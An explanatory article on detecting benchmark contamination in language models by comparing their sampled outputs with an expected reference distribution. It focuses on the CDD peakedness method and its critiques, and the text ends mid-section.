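# Detecting benchmark contamination by comparing a model's outputs with a reference distribution

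## Leaked benchmarks and the idea of an expected output distribution

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct answers that developers and researchers use to score and compare artificial intelligence systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict how a text continues by training on huge collections of text. Well-known benchmarks for these models include MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), MATH (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to repair). A benchmark score is useful as an estimate of how well a model will do on new questions of the same kind, but it is no longer a reliable estimate if the model's training data included the test questions. Researchers call this contamination or leakage. Both terms cover close variants of the test items as well as exact copies,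 although some researchers define contamination by whether it inflates scores.

Leakage is often accidental, because developers gather training text from the web, where benchmarks are also posted. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They counted an item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character snippets occurred somewhere in the text. In one public training corpus, DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU items and 40.1% of the sampled items from SQuAD, a reading test, were dirty. For 82.6% of the dirty items in that corpus, the text contained the question and correct answer exactly as they appear in the benchmark. Some of the questions had come from the web in the first place, while others had been copied into later quizzes or quoted as examples in blogs and papers.

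How much this adds to a score varies. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025)

 gives one measurement. After fine-tuning (a shorter second round of training on chosen examples) on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. The same model averaged 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. The gain was uneven: on the mathematics contest AIME25 the score rose from 21.7% to 40%, and on another contest, AMC23, it did not move.

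Benchmark leakage also affects leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model mentioned both the parameter and the software version that introduced it in its written reasoning. OpenAI compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before a test, since they may not memorise every answer but will do better than students who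 never saw them.

### Copies, variants and whole tasks

Verbatim leakage means that the training data contained the test item word for word. Variant contamination means that it contained a paraphrase, a translation or a restructured version of the item. Task-level leakage requires only that the model trained on examples of the same kind of task, whether or not those examples included the test items. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists several sources of variants: solution fragments, discussions, synthetic data and samples distilled from other models. All of these can remain after a developer has deleted the original questions.

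Experiments disagree on how much leaked items help a model with other problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in the training text. Scores rose steeply at around 100 copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to the level of models trained without the test set, so the contaminated models had learned little beyond the exact text.

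In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found a much wider effect. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, on half of the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half they held back, and rewritten items worked about as well as exact copies. Fine-tuning on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the score, which suggests that not just any practice with the subject would have produced the gain. The training probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Schaeffer's models had at most 344 million parameters and learned from raw repetition, while Spiesberger's team trained a far more capable model on worked solutions written by a stronger model.

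Leakage also differs in extent. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner et al., 2024) distinguishes leakage of a single item from leakage of a dataset, which is full if every item was in the training data and partial if at least one was. One leaked item in a thousand therefore makes a benchmark partially contaminated, though recalling that answer can add only a tenth of a percentage point to the score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding et al., 2024) also distinguishes leaks of the question alone from leaks of both question and answer. A whole dataset is easier to test than a single item because weak signals add up across items, but a positive result does not show which items leaked.

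### The outputs of a language model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The output distribution, P(y|x), is the model's probability for each possible answer y to a prompt x.

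Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Sampling draws tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and at 0 sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the model's uncertainty as how widely the probability spreads over the possible answers. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a particular text. For a text of n tokens it is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the earlier ones. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction.

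Suppose a question has three plausible one-token answers: 12, 14 and 16. The correct answer is 12. The figures below are invented.

| | Item not in training data | Item in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 12, 14 and 16 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Greedy answer | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of drawing 12 at temperature 0.5 | 0.78 | over 0.99 |
| Entropy | 1.30 bits | 0.16 bits |
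| Perplexity of the answer 12 | 1.67 | 1.02 |

Under greedy decoding the model scores the same in both columns, even though its output distribution has changed a great deal. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, scores stayed near those of clean models. Yet a single copy lowered the test-set loss (the logarithm of perplexity) below what their fitted curves predict for clean training with unlimited computing power. That prediction extrapolates from five small model sizes, so the exact comparison is shaky, but the probabilities clearly changed with fewer copies than the scores did.

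How much of P a tester can observe depends on how the developer releases the model. If the weights are open, the tester can run the model and compute the probability of any text at any setting. Some developers keep the weights private but return token probabilities. If the developer returns only text, the tester has to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. If 60 of 100 samples give the answer 12, the estimated probability of that answer is 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.05. Long answers seldom repeat exactly, so for those the tester measures how similar the samples are to one another.

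*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) points out that commercial services now reveal little beyond text. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities. Users are also losing control over sampling. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so a tester cannot use it to request greedy decoding. Some providers have also withdrawn prefill, which lets a user write the beginning of the model's reply.

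### Searching the training text or comparing behaviour

Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, divide detection methods into matching-based and comparison-based. The standard matching method searches the training text for the test items. Developers have long done this with simple rules. OpenAI looked for 13-word sequences shared by a test item and the training text for GPT-3, and for shared 50-character strings for GPT-4.

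A match between benchmark questions and training text is direct evidence of contamination, and outsiders can find matches that a developer has missed. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, word for word in one of Olmo 3's training datasets, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. But searching for matches requires access to the training data, and when Fu and colleagues checked ten leading models in October 2024, none had a fully disclosed training corpus.

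Simple matching also misses variants. Spiesberger's team collected pairs of test items and training texts that gave the same solution in different words, then applied the filters that several developers use. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Searches that allow for different wording find more. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents 36 suspected leaks that only such a search had flagged, and manual checks confirmed some of them as semantic leaks.

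Comparison methods examine the model's behaviour rather than its training data, so they can be used even when the data are secret. The survey by Xu and colleagues defines this class broadly. It includes CDD, which checks how closely a model's repeated answers resemble one another, as well as tests of whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's original question order than to a shuffled one, and studies of scores on problems from before and after a model's training. The survey places membership inference, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether an item was in its training data, under matching, although many such methods rely on output probabilities. Comparison with an expected output distribution is therefore a narrower idea that covers some methods in both of the survey's classes.

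### The reference distribution

The general form of such a method is short. Let P(y|x) be the model's output distribution for test item x, and let Q(y|x) be the reference distribution, meaning the outputs one would expect from the model if it had not trained on the item. The tester chooses a statistic d that measures the distance between the two and flags the item if

d(P(y|x), Q(y|x)) > τ,

where τ is a threshold. One common choice for d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log₂(P/Q), which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities over the model's answers. If the right-hand column of the table is P and the left-hand column is Q, it comes to 0.61 bits, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the item.

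Many methods compare a single number, such as a perplexity or a score, with the value expected without leakage, rather than specifying a full Q. A tester who flags every text with a perplexity below a fixed limit is in effect using the same reference value for easy and hard texts.

The ideal Q would come from the same model, trained in the same way on the same data without the item. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make this precise with a thought experiment. A developer collects a dataset that includes x, tosses a coin to decide whether to remove x, and then trains the model. The tester must reject the hypothesis that x was removed. Doing so properly requires knowing how the test statistic varies across many models trained without x. Outsiders do not have the training data or the exact procedure, and even if they did,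 repeatedly retraining a large model would cost too much. Schaeffer's team could make this kind of comparison only because it trained its own small models, including clean ones.

Variants of a benchmark item x make even the ideal reference distribution hard to define. If the developer removes x but leaves a close paraphrase in the training data, the retrained model may still answer from leaked material. Zhang and colleagues ask whether such training sets should count as clean.

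In practice, then, every method replaces the ideal Q with a stand-in: the model's own samples, its answers to altered questions, the outputs of a second model, or the scores of a whole population of models. The choice becomes harder for composite tasks, whose results depend on several skills or answer formats at once. Whatever the stand-in, the argument from a deviation to leakage needs four premises:

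- Effect: training on an item shifts the model's outputs in a known direction, for example towards one confident answer.
- Reference: the stand-in shows how the model would have behaved without the item in its training data.
- Exclusion: nothing other than leakage explains the shift.
- Calibration: the tester knows how often the threshold flags items that did not leak.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The exclusion premise is false if a model repeats itself without a leak, as it may on a multiple-choice question, which allows only a few answers. Fu and colleagues raise this objection to methods that treat low variation as a sign of leakage. Zhang and colleagues object on calibration grounds, arguing that nobody can bound the false positive rate without models trained on the data minus x.

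### Measuring how well a detector works

Researchers test a detector on models whose training data they know. They call an item that was in the data a member and any other item a non-member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both rates.

The AUROC, or AUC, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. For example, if 10 items in a 1,000-item benchmark have leaked, a detector with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% will flag about 6 leaked items and about 50 unleaked ones. For this reason, many researchers also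 report the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate.

Results for single items have often been poor. When Fu and colleagues tested measures of probability, memorisation and certainty on pretraining text, the AUROC mostly stayed close to 0.5. On fine-tuning data it varied widely and reached 0.99 on one dataset.

Tests of whole datasets have done better. Lau and colleagues' method, which needs only text from the model, has it predict the next token at selected points in a passage, first with the passage alone and then after other passages from the same dataset. The added passages tend to improve predictions on unfamiliar text, but on training text they more often turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Across 11 open models, the method separated training datasets from later ones with an AUROC of 0.952, slightly below the 0.961 of CoDeC, a related method that needs token probabilities.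 At a false-positive rate of 5%, however, it identified 89% of the training datasets, compared with 70% for CoDeC. Differences between older and newer texts may account for part of the separation, since the datasets not used in training were all more recent.

The same test was inconclusive on commercial models. Two Claude models replied as an assistant 93% of the time instead of continuing the passage, so their results were unusable. With DeepSeek's models and Kimi-k2.6, datasets that Lau and colleagues expected to be in the training data scored close to texts from 2026. They think this is partly because strong models predict so many tokens correctly on their own that additional passages change few of their predictions.

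## Judging a model by how much its own answers repeat

The easiest substitute for the reference distribution is a set of the suspect model's own answers. The tester samples the model many times on the same prompt and measures how similar the answers are, which requires no second model and no new questions. *Generalization or Memorization* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method based on this idea, called CDD (Contamination Detection via output Distribution). The hypothesis behind it is that training makes a model's output distribution more peaked on the training examples, so the model keeps returning to particular texts even when it samples at random. CDD needs only the sampled answers, so it also works on models whose developers withhold weights and token probabilities, as long as the tester can set the temperature.

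### Calculating peakedness

For each benchmark prompt x, the tester collects one greedy answer, s₀, and 50 samples at temperature 0.8. The tester then measures the token-level edit distance (ED) between each sample and the greedy answer. This is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Peakedness is the share of samples that come close to the greedy answer:

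Peak(x) = (number of samples with ED(sᵢ, s₀) ≤ α·l) / n

Here n is the number of samples, l is the length of the longest sample in tokens, and α sets how much difference still counts as close. Dong and colleagues chose α = 0.05 and capped l at 100 tokens, so even a long sample counts as close only if it differs by at most five edits. CDD flags the item if its peakedness exceeds the threshold ξ = 0.01.

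*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026), a later test of the method, cuts every answer off after 100 tokens. The official solutions in HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, average 69 tokens, so the comparison covers a typical solution in full. Solutions average 98 tokens in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and 193 in MATH, so the comparison covers only about half of a typical MATH solution.

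This invented example uses five samples instead of 50 and counts each word or number as one token. The question is how many eggs there are in 3 boxes if each box has 4 rows of 6. The greedy answer has 20 tokens: "Each box holds 4 times 6 eggs, which is 24, so 3 boxes hold 3 times 24, which is 72."

| Sample | Edits | Close? |
|---|---|---|
| Each box holds 4 times 6 eggs, which is 24, so 3 boxes hold 3 times 24, which is 72. | 0 | yes |
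| Each box holds 4 times 6 eggs, which is 24, so 3 boxes contain 3 times 24, which is 72. | 1 | yes |
| Each carton holds 4 times 6 eggs, which makes 24, so 3 boxes hold 3 times 24, which is 72. | 2 | no |
| There are 3 times 4 rows, or 12 rows, and 12 times 6 eggs is 72. | over 10 | no |
| A box has 24 eggs. Three boxes have 72. | over 10 | no |

The longest sample has 20 tokens, so the limit is 0.05 × 20 = 1 edit. Two of the five samples are within that limit, so the peakedness is 0.4 and CDD flags the item. All five samples reach the right answer, but the score reflects only their wording.

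Dong and colleagues first considered measuring the distance from the benchmark's official solution, but that would miss variant contamination. They instead measure the distance from the model's greedy answer, which they use as the best guess at whatever the model memorised. Variant contamination can greatly inflate scores. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), training on rephrased test items raised the HumanEval score of CodeLlama 7B, a model for writing code, from 32.9% to 67.7%.

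The formula gives odd results when answers are short. Because l comes from the longest sample, one sample of 100 tokens raises the limit to five edits for all the others. Two six-token answers that share only one token, in the same position, would then count as near-copies. If no sample is longer than 19 tokens, the limit falls below one edit and only exact copies count.

### How varied an unleaked answer should be

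CDD relies on an implicit reference distribution. A peakedness above 0.01 is evidence of leakage only if a model that hasn't been trained on a prompt would give hardly any sampled answers close to its greedy one. CDD assumes this for every prompt, whether the task allows many different answers or only a few.

Dong and colleagues support the expectation with a short calculation. If a model's output tokens have an average probability of 0.95, they write, the chance that two samples contain the same 100 consecutive tokens is about 0.005. The exact value of 0.95^100 is closer to 0.006, which makes little difference. The choice of 0.95 makes a large one:

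| Probability of each token | Chance that a sample repeats a given 100-token text | Chance of at least one exact repeat in 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 26% |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | over 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | over 99.9% |

The last column matters because peakedness is coarse. With 50 samples it can only be 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, so a threshold of 0.01 flags an item as soon as one sample comes close to the greedy answer. Even at 0.95, an unleaked item would have about a one in four chance of being falsely flagged because of exact repeats alone, and samples within five edits add to that chance.

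Lowering the sampling temperature also increases the risk. Suppose each token of the text has probability 0.95 at temperature 1, and a single alternative token has the other 0.05. At temperature 0.8, the probability of each token in the text rises to about 0.975, and the chance that a sample repeats the whole text rises from 0.6% to about 8%.

Probabilities above 0.99 are common for individual tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that about half of the tokens in models' step-by-step reasoning had an entropy below 0.01, so one candidate had a probability above 0.998. But a fifth of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672, and a few uncertain tokens are enough to make long answers diverge. An answer with 80 tokens of probability 0.999 and 20 of probability 0.8 has a 1% chance of being repeated exactly. For a 30-token answer with two tokens at 0.8 and the rest at 0.999, the chance is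 62%. How much answers vary therefore depends on how many real choices the task offers, which differs between tasks even when nothing has leaked.

A measurement by Dong and colleagues supports their expectation better than the calculation does. When CodeLlama had not trained on HumanEval, only 0.35% of the text comparisons were exact matches, so the clean model did vary its answers, at least on these tasks. A single exposure to the leaked data raised this share more than twentyfold. Yet if every item had a 0.35% chance of a match per sample, 16% of clean items would still produce at least one exact match in 50 samples. The true figure is probably lower, since matches tend to cluster on a few easy items.

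### The DetCon test

To test CDD, Dong and colleagues built DetCon, a set of 2,224 detection tasks. Each task pairs a benchmark item with a model, and the goal is to detect whether the model trained on that item. The base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, were CodeLlama and CodeGen for HumanEval, and Llama 2 and Bloom for GSM8K. The researchers simulated leaks by fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. They varied the learning rate, the amount of other training text and the number of exposures, up to 20. Some models trained on the original items, and others on rephrased versions with a different correct solution, mostly written by ChatGPT.

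The comparison included six other methods. Two search for shared n-grams, one using sequences of 13 characters and the other sequences of 13 tokens. Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of texts. Another method uses the perplexity of the original answer, and Min-k% Prob uses only that answer's least likely tokens. LLM Decontaminator, from *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, uses another language model to judge whether two texts are versions of the same item. Like n-gram matching, it is a tool for searching training data.

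| Method | HumanEval accuracy | HumanEval AUC | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams | 0.484 | – | 0.564 | – |
| Token n-grams | 0.541 | – | 0.656 | – |
| Embedding similarity | 0.524 | 0.571 | 0.592 | 0.668 |
| Perplexity | 0.513 | 0.491 | 0.497 | 0.699 |
| Min-k% Prob | 0.563 | 0.565 | 0.527 | 0.698 |
| LLM Decontaminator | 0.535 | – | 0.509 | – |
| CDD | 0.715 | 0.761 | 0.706 | 0.846 |

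CDD did best on every measure. Dong and colleagues report that it beat the best alternative by 30.2% on HumanEval and 21.8% on GSM8K. These figures are relative improvements in the average of accuracy, AUC and F1. F1 combines the share of flagged items that had leaked with the share of leaked items that the detector flags. In accuracy alone, CDD's lead on GSM8K is only five percentage points over token n-grams.

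Poor thresholds explain part of the gap. On GSM8K, the perplexity method had an accuracy of 0.497 and an F1 of 0.664, almost exactly what a detector that flagged every item would get if half of the items had leaked. Its AUC of 0.699 shows that perplexity did carry some information about leakage.

CDD's own threshold also seems to have been too low. DetCon appears to contain 1,112 leaked and 1,112 unleaked tasks. If the split is also equal within each benchmark, the true-positive rate is F(1 − A)/(1 − F), where A is accuracy and F is the F1 score. On HumanEval, where CDD's F1 was 0.694, this gives a true-positive rate of about 65% and a false-positive rate of about 22%. On GSM8K, with an F1 of 0.765, the rates are about 96% and 55%, so CDD would have flagged more than half of the maths problems that had not leaked. Dong and colleagues set α and ξ by intuition and acknowledge that other values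 could do better.

One HumanEval task illustrates the pattern CDD detects. The task is to sum the numbers with at most two digits among the first k entries of a list. Before any leak, CodeLlama wrote long, dissimilar programs, several of them wrong. After two exposures to the official one-line solution, nearly all its samples were versions of that line, usually with the variable `elem` renamed to x, a or e. After two exposures to an alternative solution that used a loop, most samples closely resembled that solution instead. Comparing the samples with the official solution would have missed this second case. Across DetCon's tests of variant contamination, CDD was the only method that still performed well.

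In an extended version of the paper, Dong and colleagues exposed the models to three different versions of each leaked item. CDD had an accuracy of 0.696 and an AUC of 0.749, while no other method exceeded 0.581 in accuracy or 0.563 in AUC.

A weakness in DetCon's controls is that the unleaked answers come from base models with no fine-tuning, so the leaked and unleaked groups differ in more than the leak. Fine-tuning on other problems in the same format might by itself make a model's answers less varied. A better control would be a model fine-tuned in the same way on everything except the test item, because its outputs would be close to the ideal reference distribution.

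Dong and colleagues concede that the base models may themselves have been contaminated. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) found matches for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions in the Pile, a public collection of text and code. CodeGen-NL, from the same family as DetCon's CodeGen model, was trained on the Pile, so some of CDD's apparent false alarms may have been correct. CDD's good results also depend on how thoroughly the models memorised the items. Sela later found that CDD did no better than chance in most tests on much smaller models.

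### ChatGPT and HumanEval

Dong and colleagues also applied CDD to two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT. They made the settings stricter to avoid false alarms. They counted only exact copies of the greedy answer (α = 0) and flagged an item only if at least 11 of its 50 samples were such copies (ξ = 0.2).

They compared HumanEval with two other sets of problems. The first, HumanEval_R, was a version of HumanEval with changed function signatures, different example tests, and task descriptions translated into German, French and Chinese. The second was 90 of the easiest problems that Codeforces, a programming-contest website, had published since May 2023, after ChatGPT's training data ended.

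| Problems | Version | Solved | Average peakedness | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0613 | 61.3% | 0.131 | 23.8% |
| HumanEval | 1106 | 72.5% | 0.233 | 41.5% |
| HumanEval_R | 0613 | 43.0% | 0.046 | 9.8% |
| HumanEval_R | 1106 | 46.8% | 0.059 | 11.0% |
| Codeforces | 0613 | 6.2% | 0.005 | 0% |
| Codeforces | 1106 | 7.9% | 0.006 | 0% |

From these results they conclude that ChatGPT had probably trained on HumanEval and that the contamination became more serious over time.

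The new Codeforces problems are a poor reference for HumanEval. ChatGPT solved fewer than 8% of them, and a model that cannot solve a problem has no settled solution to repeat, so its answers would probably have varied whether or not HumanEval had leaked. HumanEval's tasks, which *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) describes as "short and mostly simple", are easier than programming contest problems. Length also strongly affects exact matches. If every token has a probability of 0.97, a sample has a 40% chance of repeating a 30-token program but only a 5% chance of repeating a 100-token one, and the 20% threshold lies between the two. The contrast between HumanEval and Codeforces therefore mixes any effect of leakage with the effects of difficulty and length.

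HumanEval_R is a much closer match. ChatGPT still solved more than 40% of the rewritten tasks, but its average peakedness was lower than on HumanEval, by about two-thirds for the older version and three-quarters for the newer one. From the older version to the newer, peakedness rose by 0.101 on HumanEval but only 0.014 on HumanEval_R. If the newer model had only become more confident about programming, we would expect a larger rise on the rewritten tasks too. This favours leakage, although the translations may have made the tasks harder and the answers more varied.

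In the extended version of the paper, Dong and colleagues also measured 15 open models on HumanEval. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7b-instruct solved 65% of the tasks with an average peakedness of 0.089, and CodeQwen1.5-7b-Chat solved 64% with 0.110. The older version of ChatGPT solved slightly fewer tasks, and its peakedness was only a little higher, at 0.131. The newer version's peakedness was clearly higher, at 0.233, but no open model solved as many tasks, so there is no equally capable one to compare it with.

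In the same data, peakedness was also higher in models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests. The three such models had averages between 0.089 and 0.110, while the twelve others ranged from 0.011 to 0.065. Dong and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning exposed the models to variants of the test items. The tuning might also make a model's answers more uniform on every prompt, and measurements on HumanEval alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

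The study can no longer be repeated as it was run. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for version 1106, and newer models restrict the settings that CDD needs. According to an error message quoted by a user in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, GPT-5 accepts only a temperature of 1, which rules out both the greedy answer and samples at 0.8. A user in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature when its reasoning is off. A tester could instead compare the samples with one another, using another formula from Dong and colleagues. But samples at temperature 1 vary more, so the old thresholds would no longer apply.

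### Scoring a model without its repeated answers

Dong and colleagues use the same signal to estimate what a contaminated model would have scored without the leak. Their method, TED (Trustworthy Evaluation via output Distribution), discards every sample within two edits of the greedy answer, removes duplicates from the rest and scores what remains. To test it, they built ComiEval, a set of 560 tasks that each pair a contaminated model with its clean counterpart. If TED works, the contaminated model's corrected score should match the clean model's score.

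The next table shows how each rule affects the share of problems solved as the number of exposures to the leaked items grows.

| Samples scored | 0 exposures | 1 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 0.219 | 0.257 | 0.553 | 0.846 | 0.930 |
| Without duplicates | 0.212 | 0.244 | 0.486 | 0.740 | 0.831 |
| Without near-greedy samples | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.371 | 0.335 | 0.320 |
| TED (both rules) | 0.209 | 0.241 | 0.364 | 0.321 | 0.308 |

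After 20 exposures, TED cuts the score from 0.930 to 0.308, and nearly all of the reduction comes from discarding near-greedy samples. The clean model's score drops only slightly, from 0.219 to 0.209. But the corrected score is still about 40% above the clean score after 20 exposures, and 66% above it after seven. After a single exposure, which Sela considers the most realistic case, TED removes less than half of the inflation.

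TED also penalises a model whose answers repeat because a problem is easy. Suppose 40 of 50 samples are near-copies of a correct greedy answer, and the other ten are distinct, with four correct and six wrong. The plain score is 44/50, or 0.88, and the TED score is 4/10, or 0.40. These scores are the same whether the model memorised the answer or can solve the problem. TED lowered the newer ChatGPT version's HumanEval score from 0.725 to 0.596, but this drop alone does not show how much of the original score was due to leakage.

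Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2025) later found in *LNE-Blocking* that TED can leave a contaminated model's score too high or push it too low. They trained models on benchmark items for 20 rounds and averaged the results over the last third. For CodeLlama on HumanEval, TED left the score at 0.375, well above the clean model's 0.218. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, it cut a score of 0.995 to 0.050, although the clean model had scored 0.719. The researchers had raised TED's edit limit from 2 to 50 for the maths problems because 50 worked best across their two models. At that limit, TED lowered the clean Llama 3.1's score only slightly, to 0.704.

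Hou and colleagues attribute the problem to random sampling. When a memorised answer dominates the output distribution, 50 samples contain too few other answers for a reliable estimate. The few that remain are also unrepresentative. If a model almost always reproduces a correct solution, a sample that differs from it by more than 50 tokens is probably wrong. If every sample lies within that limit, TED has no samples left to score.

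Their alternative, LNE-Blocking, blocks the model's most likely token at the start of the answer instead of relying on chance to produce a different answer. It does this for more token positions when the entropy is lower, then continues with greedy decoding. On the heavily contaminated Llama 3.1, this gave 0.488, compared with 0.555 for the clean model under greedy decoding. The method needs token probabilities, so it lacks the main advantage of CDD and TED.

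Other researchers have tried to correct the model itself. According to *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026), earlier methods replace the neurons responsible for shortcuts or train the model to bring its output distribution closer to a clean reference. Both require an uncontaminated model, and their developers checked only the overall benchmark score. The paper proposes a method that doesn't need an uncontaminated model and evaluates it on each item by measuring distances between output distributions.

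## When repeated answers do and do not mean leakage

CDD can miss a leak, because a model trained on an item may still word its answer differently every time. It can also raise a false alarm if the model repeats itself on an item that wasn't in its training data.

### Leaked items with varied answers

Sela looked for missed leaks in three small Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. GSM8K and MATH each supplied 500 problems: 300 for ordinary training, 100 to leak and 100 to hold back. HumanEval is smaller, so its split was 100, 32 and 32. The fine-tuning data included 0, 1, 5 or 10 copies of the leaked problems with their solutions. In the main comparison, training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data, so the models saw each copy three times.

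Sela also varied how many of each model's parameters the training could change. In the largest model, LoRA trains about 786,000 parameters at rank 8 and about 25 million at rank 256, while full fine-tuning trains all of them. Sela then tested whether the detectors could distinguish leaked problems from held-back ones in the same fine-tuned model, so any general effect of the fine-tuning applies to both groups, unlike in DetCon.

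The table gives the accuracy of CDD and perplexity on the largest model, where 0.50 is guessing.

| Training | Copies | GSM8K: CDD | GSM8K: perplexity | HumanEval: CDD | HumanEval: perplexity | MATH: CDD | MATH: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| | 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
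| LoRA, rank 256 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| | 5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| | 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Full | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| | 5 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| | 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

CDD's accuracy exceeded 0.55 in 7 of the 27 conditions, compared with 26 for perplexity and 25 for Min-k% Prob. With a single copy in the training data, CDD's accuracy never exceeded 0.53.

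In one leaked GSM8K problem, for example, Martha loses half of her 18 crayons and buys 20 more, so she has 29. After thirty exposures with rank-8 LoRA, the model's greedy answer was 42 and one of its samples gave 38. Both outputs imitated GSM8K's style of worked arithmetic but shared little wording. The fully fine-tuned model reproduced the official solution in both its greedy output and its sample.

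Sela concludes that CDD works only when the model's output collapses, meaning that the model gives almost the same text each time it is sampled. Learning alone did not cause collapse in the rank-8 condition with ten copies of GSM8K, where the training loss fell from 2.35 to 1.26 but peakedness stayed at zero. Across the GSM8K experiments, CDD became accurate only when the final loss was below about 0.5, and not always then. Training for 20 epochs instead of three produced collapse, and CDD's accuracy with rank-8 LoRA rose to 0.92.

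Sela tried 14 values of the edit limit, temperature and number of samples on the rank-8 model, and CDD's accuracy never exceeded 0.53. The choice of problems did not explain this result. Over nine random splits of GSM8K, CDD averaged 0.502 and perplexity 0.757.

The count of 26 conditions makes perplexity look better than it is. Sela fitted CDD's threshold to the test items and apparently did the same for perplexity. Even if the scores are pure noise, a threshold fitted this way gives an average accuracy of about 0.54 with 100 leaked and 100 clean items, and about 0.57 with HumanEval's 32 and 32. CDD gains little from this because most of its scores tie at zero. Perplexity's lowest results, from 0.53 to 0.59, are therefore weak evidence that it detected anything. Its lead under heavy contamination is solid, however, because at ten copies its AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was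 higher than CDD's in every setting that Sela reports.

After full fine-tuning on MATH with ten copies, CDD reached only 0.51, while perplexity reached 0.98. Sela does not identify the cause. The length of MATH solutions cannot fully explain the failure, because CDD reached 0.83 on the same benchmark with rank-256 LoRA.

### Why two studies rank the detectors in opposite order

In DetCon, Dong and colleagues found that CDD clearly outperformed perplexity. Sela found the reverse. The two sets of experiments differ in at least five ways:

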